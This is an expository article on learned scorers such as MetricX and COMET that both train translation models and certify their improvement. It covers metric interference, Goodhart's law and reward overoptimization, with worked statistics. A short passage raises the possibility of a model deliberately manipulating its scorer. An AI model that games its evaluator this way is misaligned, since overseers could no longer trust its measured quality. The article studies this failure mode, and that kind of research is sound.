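# When the same learned scorer trains a model and certifies its improvement

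## Scorers that train models and scorers that grade them

In January 2026 Google presented TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models trained partly to do well on MetricX, a program that scores translation quality. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) gives an average MetricX score of 3.09 for the largest model, compared with 4.04 for the model it was trained from. Lower scores are better, and the team described the difference as "a marked increase in translation fidelity".

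MetricX is a learned scorer, a model that takes in a generated text, usually with the input that prompted it, and returns a quality score. Developers first used such scorers to compare finished systems, because human evaluation is slow and expensive, but they now also use them to train systems. When one scorer does both jobs, a better score may mean that the texts improved or that the model learned to write whatever the scorer overrates. Most of the evidence on how to distinguish these two explanations comes from machine translation, where researchers have checked scorers against human raters for well over a decade.

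### How a scorer learns from human ratings

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), an early learned scorer, shows the basic method. It is trained on triples of a reference sentence written by a person, a candidate sentence written by a machine, and a human rating *y* of the candidate. A pretrained language model, BERT, turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a predicted rating *ŷ*. Training adjusts the whole model to minimize the average of (*y* − *ŷ*)² over the rated examples, typically a few thousand. The finished scorer can then rate pairs that no person has looked at.

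A scorer can also learn from comparisons. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained one version of their scorer on pairs of translations in which people had rated one above the other. Training moved the better translation closer than the worse one to the source and the reference in the model's internal space. Reward models, which developers use to train chat assistants, mostly learn from comparisons too. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))), where *s* is the score, and training adjusts the scores to best fit people's choices.

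Whether it trains a model or grades one, a learned scorer imitates judgments of past outputs. Sellam and colleagues warned that as translation systems improve, a scorer fitted to ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019. Training a model against the scorer also moves the model's outputs away from the rated examples, in a direction partly determined by the scorer's errors.

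The translation ratings come mostly from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. In its older protocol, direct assessment, raters give each translation a number from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. A minor error usually adds 1 penalty point and a major one 5, so a passage with two major errors and one minor error scores 11. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper protocol, ESA, that drops the categories. Annotators mark minor and major errors, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100 with their markings in view. One annotator gave 70 to a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) sets out a newer variant in which annotators see several translations of the same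 text together and score ranges are tied to written descriptions.

These ratings also contain measurement error. On the same English–German translations, WMT's annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the MQM annotators hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53. Yet the two groups put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order, and ESA ratings matched WMT's order just as often. The choice of annotators therefore affects the level of human scores much more than the ranking of systems.

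Google also ran an MQM evaluation of TranslateGemma, which supports part of the MetricX result. Professional translators found the largest model better than its predecessor in seven of ten language pairs, on par with it in the two pairs with German as the target, and worse from Japanese into English. For English to German, MetricX had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19, a drop of about a quarter, while the human error scores were 2.3 for the new model and 2.2 for the old. The two evaluations used different texts, so the human scores don't directly refute the MetricX result, but they do show that a drop of that size is not enough by itself to establish that translation improved.

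### The scorers

A handful of scorers recur throughout this research.

- BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference, and chrF counts shared character sequences. They are fixed formulas.
- BLEURT predicts a human rating from the text and the reference.
- COMET reads the source text as well as the translation and the reference.
- CometKiwi, from Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, does without the reference. Researchers call this quality estimation, hence the label "QE" on many scorers.
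- XCOMET, from Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, returns a score and also marks the errors it detects, with their severity.
- MetricX is Google's scorer and predicts error scores on the MQM scale. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, describe the version behind TranslateGemma.
- GEMBA needs no fitting to ratings. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, simply prompted a GPT model to rate a translation, in the best-known version from 0 to 100.
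- Reward models cover many tasks at once, and often also score matters such as whether an assistant rightly refused a request.

### How a scorer gets into the outputs

The most direct way to use a scorer does not change the model. The system generates many candidates for each input, and the scorer picks one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the candidate that the scorer rates most similar to all the others.

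Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each source sentence the model writes *K* translations, and the scorer gives each a reward *r*. The method then computes an advantage for translation *i*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r}) + \varepsilon}$$

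Here **r** is the list of *K* rewards, std is their standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Training makes translations that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Only differences within the group affect the update, so if the scorer slightly overrates some habit of phrasing, every group that contains the habit pushes the model toward it.

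Preference training replaces the rewards with labeled pairs. In one set-up, *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025) paired two translations of each source, one from the model being trained and one from GPT-4o. The translation with the higher COMET score was labeled the good example, and the model learned to favor it. The paper then reported its results in COMET scores.

A scorer can also influence a model through its training data. For TranslateGemma, Google drew 128 translations of each source text from its Gemini 2.5 Flash model and kept the ones that MetricX scored best. Google had already used MetricX to help choose the source texts, and later used it as one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. MetricX therefore shaped the model at three points before grading it, though the other four rewards presumably diluted its influence at the third.

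### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give the problem a name, metric interference, and a formal definition. Ordinary evaluation looks like this:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r)$$

The input is *x*, for instance a German sentence. The model under evaluation is *h*, so *h(x)* is its output. The reference is *r*, which some scorers ignore. The scorer is 𝓜, and *q̂* is its estimate of quality; the hat marks it as an estimate and not quality itself. Under interference the formula becomes:

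$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \mathcal{M}'), r)$$

The output now depends on 𝓜′, the scorer that helped produce it. If 𝓜′ and 𝓜 are the same, the scorer is grading text it helped select. Pombal and colleagues call interference direct when the scorer picks among finished candidates, and indirect when it affects the model's weights θ through training or data filtering. They write the output in the indirect case as *h(x; θ(𝓜))*. They expected direct interference to do more damage, and tested both kinds.

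The definition also covers the case in which 𝓜′ and 𝓜 are different scorers with a spurious correlation, meaning that they agree more than they would from tracking quality alone. This extra agreement, which arises when both overrate the same bad translations, weakens the evidence they provide. Agreement that comes only from tracking quality does not.

This problem differs from test questions leaking into training data, and it needs different remedies. New test material guards against leakage, but it doesn't correct an error that the scorer makes on every input. Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA on material from December 2022, and OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of its models' training data, so a GPT model could hardly have memorized the test. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska and colleagues tested the previous MetricX on deliberately damaged translations. It scored the intact version higher in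 only 38% of cases when the damaged one repeated the whole translation, and in 58% when part of the translation was missing. The new version gets at least 96% right on both tests. Training examples with missing text helped it detect omissions, while the researchers found that it learned to detect duplication without special examples. A model trained against the old scorer could have learned to leave things out, and that scorer would still have rated it highly on new sentences.

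A held-out scorer, one with no part in training or selection, can catch that kind of error if it doesn't have the same flaw. It doesn't protect against memorization, because a model that reproduces a reference translation it has seen before will get a high score from any scorer.

### Degrees of overlap

Many papers therefore train on one scorer and report results from another. How much this helps depends on how much the two scorers have in common, which is hard to judge from their names.

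Sometimes the training scorer and the grading scorer are the same model. In Google's main entries to the 2024 metrics contest, MetricX-24 and its quality estimation (QE) version had identical weights, but only MetricX-24 received the reference translation. A model trained on the QE version and evaluated with the other is therefore graded by the same scorer with a different input. The TranslateGemma team used MetricX-24 with an empty reference as a reward and identified its evaluation scorer only as MetricX 24, without stating its size or whether it received references.

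Different scorers from the same family are easier to mistake for independent ones. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues rewarded their models partly with CometKiwi, then reported COMET-22 as a check with "no overlap with the reward family". But CometKiwi is built on the COMET framework, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) treats the two as the reference-free and reference-based forms of the same thing. Their main finding still holds because their primary measure was chrF++, a variant of chrF, which rose in all 13 languages.

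*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained versions of a small model with different rewards, and which version came out ahead depended on the scorer. From English into Chinese, the version rewarded with BLEU scored 33.7 on BLEU and 60.6 on CometKiwi, while the version rewarded with CometKiwi scored 24.3 and 69.8. XCOMET, which was not used in training, scored the CometKiwi-trained version eleven points higher. That version may translate better, or XCOMET may share a weakness with CometKiwi, whose architecture it uses. These scores are not enough to tell which.

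Scorers from rival laboratories may still have learned from the same people. BLEURT, COMET, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX have all drawn on WMT ratings. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, took half of its final reward from chrF++ and half from MetricX, and reports results in XCOMET. The two learned scorers come from different makers and are built on different language models, but both may have learned to miss the errors that WMT's annotators tended to miss. The same concern applies to TranslateGemma's gain on COMET-22, from 83.1 to 84.4, which Google offers as evidence that the improvement carries over to metrics it had not explicitly optimized for. Older, formula-based metrics are not always independent of learned scorers either, since Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT to predict BLEU and ROUGE before training it on any human ratings.

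Finally, the scorer and the translator may be built on the same language model. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt MetricX on Gemma 3, which Google also turned into TranslateGemma. Grading TranslateGemma with MetricX-25 would avoid the exact scorer used in training but would still use one Gemma 3 derivative to grade another. *SSR-Zero* (2025) trains a translation model on its own scores and evaluates it with XCOMET and CometKiwi. This separates the training scorer from the evaluation scorers more cleanly, at least for the version that learns only from its own scores; another version adds COMET to the reward.

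Two scorers with identical weights make the same errors. Scorers trained on the same ratings or built from the same base model are more likely to share errors, but how much more likely has to be measured. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores on individual translations, but that figure doesn't separate errors the two scorers share from judgments they both get right.

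### One job, two research communities

People who train chat assistants ran into these difficulties separately. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both rate the quality of generated text, and that the two research communities barely read each other's work. He collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and classified the works they cite by keywords in titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers stayed within their field. Keywords can miss relevant papers (a paper on translation evaluation need not contain the word "metric"), but the gap is wide and held steady across the years.

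Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on RewardBench-M, a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark includes a hard set of translation pairs in which the scorer must pick the translation that people rated higher. He compared CometKiwi with the two best models from the benchmark's own tests, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 32B. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi got 86% correct, against 80% and 79% for the other two. Into German it scored 68%, a point behind Aya. Into English it lost badly, scoring 59% from Chinese against GPT-4o's 77%. The results are mixed, and both rivals are 2024 models, but the RewardBench-M paper had called for more sophisticated methods without trying an existing metric.

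In a second experiment, more relevant to held-out scorers, Gehrmann had several language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their articles. The best model had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgments, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated scorer fitted to such judgments. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from rival companies, agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas human raters agree 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models respond to similar features of the text. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not guarantee that it is independent.

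Gehrmann still wants the fields to stay separate, sharing methods but not models. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. BLEURT, for example, came out in 2020 and went through WMT's comparison with human raters before other researchers tried it as a reward. That comparison covered translations that nobody had optimized for BLEURT, so its result does not necessarily apply to translations optimized for it.

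## What a gain on the training scorer can prove in theory

When a developer uses a scorer to choose a model's outputs, part of the rise in score usually comes from better text and part from scoring errors that the selection favored. A simple statistical model is enough to calculate how much each contributes.

### Keeping the best of *n*

Write the score of an output as

$$M = Q + e$$

where *Q* is its quality and *e* is the scorer's error. Both differ among the candidates that a system writes for one source text. Assume for now that *Q* and *e* are independent and normal (bell-shaped) with mean zero, so that the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. The system writes *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest *M*.

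On average, the largest of *n* normal draws lies some number of standard deviations, *c*ₙ, above the mean. That number is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The average score therefore rises by

$$\Delta M = c_n\sqrt{\text{var}(M)}, \qquad \text{var}(M) = \text{var}(Q) + \text{var}(e)$$

To find the rise in quality, split *Q* into a part that moves with the score and a remainder *u*:

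$$Q = bM + u, \qquad b = \frac{\text{cov}(Q, M)}{\text{var}(M)} = \frac{\text{var}(Q)}{\text{var}(M)}$$

The covariance of *Q* and *M* is just var(*Q*), because *Q* is independent of *e*. This choice of *b* leaves *u* uncorrelated with *M*, which in the normal model also makes it independent of *M*. Choosing a candidate for its *M* therefore leaves the average of *u* at zero, and

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\text{var}(Q)}{\text{var}(M)}\,\Delta M$$

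If var(*Q*) = 1, var(*e*) = 3 and *n* = 16, the standard deviation of *M* is 2, and the gain in score is 1.766 × 2 = 3.53. Quality rises by a quarter of that, 0.88, and the remaining 2.65 is error.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same fraction for reward models. Decision theorists already knew the effect. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that the option with the best estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are each worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

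The fraction var(*Q*)/var(*M*) doesn't depend on *n*, so in this model stricter selection always raises quality, by a constant and possibly small fraction of the gain in score. The correlation between score and quality falls, however, from 0.50 among all candidates in the example to 0.30 among the winners of best-of-16 selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove for normal variables that this correlation shrinks to zero as selection gets stricter, even while quality keeps rising. They call the result benign. A scorer may therefore have led to better text even if it agrees less with human raters on the optimized text.

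### What a second scorer adds

Now grade the chosen outputs with a held-out scorer, *M′* = *Q* + *e′*, whose error is again independent of quality. The same argument gives its expected gain:

$$\Delta M' = \frac{\text{var}(Q) + \text{cov}(e, e')}{\text{var}(M)}\,\Delta M$$

If the two errors are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to Δ*Q*, so the average gain on the held-out scorer is the true gain, 0.88. If *e′* has the same variance as *e*, the measured gain rises with the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.25 gives a gain of 1.55. A correlation of 0.5 gives a covariance of 1.5 and a gain of 2.21, two and a half times the true gain. At a correlation of 1, the second scorer is a copy of the first and the gain is 3.53 again.

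The variance of *e′* affects the bias only through the covariance, so a less accurate scorer can give a less biased estimate of the gain. A crude scorer with an error variance of 15, five times that of the training scorer, but with no shared error, would give an average gain of 0.88 over 1,000 source texts, with a standard error of about 0.13. The more accurate scorer with correlated errors would give 2.21 with a much smaller standard error, but that figure would be too high. This is why the rise in chrF++ that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues reported was better evidence than the rise in COMET-22, although COMET is usually the better metric.

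The correlation between two scorers doesn't show how much error they share. In the example, *M* and *M′* correlate at 0.25 if their errors are independent and at 0.63 if their errors correlate at 0.5. But two better scorers, each with an error variance of 0.6, would also correlate at 0.63 even if they shared no error. Telling these cases apart requires an outside estimate of quality, usually human ratings.

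### How strong the evidence is

The value of a reported gain as evidence depends on a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{reported gain} \mid \text{quality rose})}{P(\text{reported gain} \mid \text{quality did not rise})}$$

A reported gain is strong evidence that quality rose when the likelihood ratio is far above 1, meaning the report would be much more likely if quality had risen than if it hadn't. If the ratio is 1, the report is equally likely in both cases and so provides no evidence.

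Now suppose the candidates don't differ in quality at all, so that var(*Q*) = 0 and var(*e*) = 4. The scores have the same spread as in the worked example, so keeping the best of 16 again raises the training score by 3.53, but quality gains nothing, compared with 0.88 before. The ratio here is exactly 1. Real cases are less tidy, but a gain is still weak evidence of better quality when optimization would have produced it anyway. TranslateGemma's lower MetricX score is likewise what one would expect from a successful training run, whether or not its translations improved.

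A held-out scorer with independent errors easily separates the two cases. It shows a gain of 0.88 in the first and zero in the second, with a standard error of about 0.06 for 1,000 source texts. If its errors correlate with the training scorer's, the two cases can't be told apart without measuring that correlation. For example, a gain of 2.21 on the held-out scorer fits the first case if the correlation is 0.5 and fits the second equally well if it is 0.625.

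The training scorer still has some uses. If its score doesn't rise, the optimization probably failed. A developer who has human ratings for similar candidates can also estimate var(*Q*)/var(*M*) and multiply the reported gain by that ratio, which reduces it from 3.53 to 0.88 in the example. The evidence about quality then comes from the ratings, since the score measures only how much selection took place.

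### Why a larger test set does not help

Averaging over more source texts reduces sampling noise but not bias. For the held-out scorer whose errors correlate with the training scorer's at 0.5, the average gain has a standard error of about 0.17 with 100 source texts and about 0.017 with 10,000, but both averages center on 2.21. The larger test estimates the same biased gain more precisely, and a significance test on it only confirms that the score went up.

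Overusing one test set has a different cause from this problem and, unlike it, can be fixed with fresh data, though people sometimes confuse the two. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated overuse with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout set but did no better than chance on new data.

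Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy. If its values on the training and holdout sets are close, the algorithm returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout data. If they differ, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. A holdout set of moderate size can then support very many checks, as long as few of them detect overfitting.

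Like new test material, Thresholdout protects against overfitting to particular test items but not against an error that the scorer makes on every item. The two problems can also occur together. A team that repeatedly uses a held-out scorer to decide which version of a model to keep is selecting on that scorer, even if the scorer was never used in training. The scorer's errors then start to favor the version the team keeps.

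### Where the normal model fails

The model so far is fairly favorable to the training scorer, because in it quality always rises with the score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, classify the ways optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal, and their categories help show what the model leaves out.

The worked example shows the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. This happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, nevertheless rates it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to discount the measured score.

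The extremal variant is worse because selection reaches outputs where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a relation that was only approximate, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, from one that actually changes beyond some point. Either can happen to a learned scorer. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model fitted to answers where the longer ones were always better. It learns that longer is better at any length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in its training data.

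A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little warning there can be. A model has three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, with a probability of 0.49 each and quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with a probability of 0.02 and quality of 0.4, but it has a feature that the scorer wrongly likes. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Keeping the best of *n* then has these effects:

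| Candidates | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

As the sample grows, the score keeps rising. Quality improves at first, then drops well below its starting point, because a large enough sample nearly always contains one of the rare bad outputs that the scorer overrates. Yet on unselected outputs, this scorer's correlation with quality is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for the scorer in the normal example. Its one serious error affects 2% of outputs, so an ordinary validation study would barely detect it.

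Causal failures arise when someone acts on the system instead of choosing among its existing outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, after which two tests that used to agree may agree less. In a text example, Gao and colleagues suppose that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long. Training a model to write longer answers would then make them longer without making them more informative.

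The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals, such as a developer who tunes a system to the metric a contest will use. A model that deliberately manipulated its scorer would be another case. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not carry over to models that could.

### Heavy-tailed error

Regressional error can also make a higher score useless as evidence of better quality if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high score usually reflects both extra quality and extra error when the error is normally distributed, but when the error is heavy-tailed, the score more likely reflects one enormous error on an output of ordinary quality.

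Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into theorems about what happens when only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold rises without limit. They assume that error and quality are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the kept outputs returns to the average for unselected outputs. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper bound, expected quality instead grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimization is useless or harmful.

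The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, doesn't solve this. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of outputs have moved. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some trained model has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Such a model gives a small probability *c*/*t* to outputs that score above *t*. These outputs add about *c* to the average, and their contribution to the KL divergence vanishes as *t* grows. Best-of-*n* selection is more limited. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the score it attains grows no faster than a power of log *n*, though the power is larger for heavier tails. This limits how far the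 score can inflate but doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, including on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the ones they found scored too low and were too improbable to help a model exploit the scorer. This is indirect evidence about the tails of the scorers' errors, because they observed only scores, and a stronger search might have found sequences that were easier to exploit.

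If error is light-tailed, though, something else must explain the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, and they give an example of how this can erase the gain. Quality is normal with variance 1. The scorer is perfect on outputs more than one standard deviation from average quality, and its error on the middling outputs is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But the very highest scores nearly all belong to middling outputs, so when only those scores are selected, expected quality falls back to average.

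Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the corresponding results for best-of-*n* when quality has a maximum:

- With independent normal error, quality approaches the maximum as *n* grows.
- With Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, it levels off below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average.
- If the error is normal but varies most on bad outputs, selection can end up worse than picking at random. One simulated scorer that failed in this way still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

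Their tests on real reward models are more reassuring. The top eighth of scores contained worse-than-average outputs in only six of 65 combinations of model and task, all on one programming benchmark. The tests used 32 candidates per prompt, so they don't show what happens under stronger optimization.

Dependence between error and quality is easy to detect in the all-normal case. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula then gives the real fraction of the score gain as (var(*Q*) + *c*)/(var(*Q*) + var(*e*) + 2*c*), where *c* is the covariance of quality and error. With the variances of 1 and 3 used above, the fraction is zero at *c* = −1 and negative below that. But such a scorer would also have a zero or negative correlation with quality on ordinary outputs, so nobody would have adopted it. Dependence is more dangerous when it occurs only in high-scoring outputs, because validation data rarely contain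 them.

### The scorer as a text generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object to a whole class of scorers on different grounds. A reference-free scorer computes *M*(*x*, *y*) from an input *x* and an output *y*. A translation model also assigns a value to each output *y* given *x*, and a search procedure then looks for the output with the highest value. The same can be done with the scorer:

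$$g(x) = \arg\max_y M(x, y)$$

The scorer can itself generate text, though perhaps slowly, by searching for the output it scores highest. No other system can beat that output by the scorer's own standard. The argument is that grading with the scorer therefore amounts to measuring how closely other systems' outputs resemble that one. A better translation would lose points for being different. The argument applies to CometKiwi, GEMBA and most reward models, which all score text without a reference.

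They first tested whether the translation a metric scores highest can be found. For Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, they ran that model. For COMET-QE, a forerunner of CometKiwi, they generated a set of candidates and kept the highest-scoring one. This raised the German–English score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the 2019 WMT contest. BLEURT, which unlike these two metrics uses reference translations, rated many of the optimized outputs average or worse. One output mistranslated the German word *Kater*, which can mean hangover or tomcat, so a man with a mighty hangover had "only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this higher than the correct human translation.

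Deutsch and colleagues next treated the optimized outputs as references and measured how similar each system's translations were to them. Across systems, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE scores. They concluded that reference-free metrics should be used for diagnosis and not for measuring progress.

The formal part of the argument proves less than it seems to. A perfect scorer, with *M* = *Q*, also has a highest-scoring output and is also a generator in this sense, yet nobody would object to grading with it. Having a maximum also doesn't make a scorer a measure of resemblance to that maximum, since two very different translations can both score near the top. Only data can show whether a given scorer makes the error of penalizing good text for being unfamiliar.

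The high correlations aren't conclusive either. Good systems resemble any decent translation more than bad systems do, so a scorer that tracked quality well would probably produce similar figures. In 2021, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues checked directly whether Prism-src ranked systems too high when their output resembled its own, and found no such pattern. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists but did not visibly damage the rankings in that study, which is a considerably weaker claim than the one their recommendation depends on. They also evaluated the optimized outputs with BLEURT instead of human ratings, because collecting comparable ratings would have meant having people rate the other systems again.

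The search result holds despite these objections. Anyone with a reference-free scorer can raise its score at test time without improving the underlying model, and the jump in COMET-QE shows how easy this is. The claim about resemblance is most convincing for Prism-src, which is a translation model. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker for COMET-QE, which learned from human ratings that included ratings of human translations.

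Developers have kept using such scorers, partly because they lack an alternative. References are expensive, and for open-ended dialogue it is hard to say what one should contain, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. A reference helps because the system can't see it at test time and so can't search directly for the output that matches it best, but having one doesn't make a scorer safe. Minimum Bayes risk decoding partly gets around this obstacle by using the system's other candidates in place of the missing reference. And if the scorer overrates some habit of phrasing whatever the reference contains, optimization can exploit that error without access to the reference.

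## Agreement with human judgment at system level and segment level

How much of a score gain is real depends on the scorer's error, which researchers measure by comparing the scorer with human raters on the same texts. This comparison, called meta-evaluation, is done at two levels. System-level agreement is how well the scorer matches the raters on the average scores of whole translation systems. Segment-level agreement is how well it matches them on individual outputs, ideally different translations of the same source text. A scorer can do very well at one level and badly at the other. Training and selection depend on segment-level agreement, but developers usually cite system-level agreement in a scorer's favor.

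### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose human raters give systems A, B and C average scores of 80, 79 and 70, and a scorer gives them 84, 85 and 78. The traditional measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2 \, \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

Here *hᵢ* is the human average for system *i*, *mᵢ* is the scorer's average, and the bars mark means over all systems. The correlation is a nearly perfect 0.975, but the scorer ranks A and B in the wrong order. System C is so much worse than the others that it accounts for almost all of the correlation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that a few outlying systems in real contest data can likewise make a metric look much more reliable than it is.

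Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used a measure closer to the decision developers face, which is whether one system is better than another. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the scorer and the raters put in the same order:

$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P} \mathbb 1\left[\text{sgn}(m_i - m_j) = \text{sgn}(h_i - h_j)\right]$$

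𝒫 is the set of pairs, sgn is the sign of a difference, and the bracket equals 1 when the signs match. In the example, the scorer gets two of the three pairs right, so its accuracy is 0.67.

That treats the mistake about A and B as seriously as any other, although the raters barely distinguished the two systems. Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the uncertainty into account. For each pair it compares two p-values, one from the human scores and one from the scorer's:

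$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

The p-values come from a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual segments and records how often system *i* gets a lead at least as large as its actual one. Suppose the p-value for A's lead over B is 0.40 from the raters' scores and 0.60 from the scorer's. Neither value clearly favors one system, so the pair contributes 0.80. If the two clear pairs contribute 0.99 each, SPA is 0.93. If the raters' scores had strongly favored A (0.01) and the scorer's had strongly favored B (0.99), the pair would contribute only 0.02 and SPA would drop to 0.67.

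Ties complicate matters at the segment level. Raters often give two translations of a sentence the same score, while a learned scorer, which returns many decimals, almost never does. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, therefore give credit for predicting a tie:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

*C* is the number of pairs that the raters and the scorer put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. *T*ₕ is the number of pairs that only the raters tied, *T*ₘ the number that only the scorer tied, and *T*ₕₘ the number that both tied. Tie calibration treats any two scores within a threshold ε of each other as tied, and chooses the ε that gives the highest accuracy. If raters give three translations 90, 90 and 60 and the scorer gives them 85, 83 and 70, the accuracy is 2/3 without calibration and 1 with ε = 2. In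 practice, the same ε has to be used for all the source texts. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found tie calibration unreliable. The paper itself uses only system-level measures.

### One scorer, two correlations

Both levels can be worked out for a single scorer with the normal model of score = quality + error. Let the average quality of systems vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the quality of different outputs for the same input with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer's error has a standard deviation of 5 on each segment, and the test set has 400 segments. If the errors are independent and average zero, the error in a system's average score is only 5/√400 = 0.25. The correlation between score and quality is the standard deviation of quality divided by that of the score:

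$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.25^2}} = 0.97 \qquad r_{\text{segment}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2}} = 0.37$$

| | Whole systems | Outputs for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 92% | 62% |
| Expected quality per point of score difference | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The last row gives the squared correlation, which in this model equals var(*Q*)/var(*M*), the fraction of a score gain that is real. Someone who knows only the system-level figure would expect 94% of a gain to be real, but when the gain comes from choosing among outputs, only 14% of it is.

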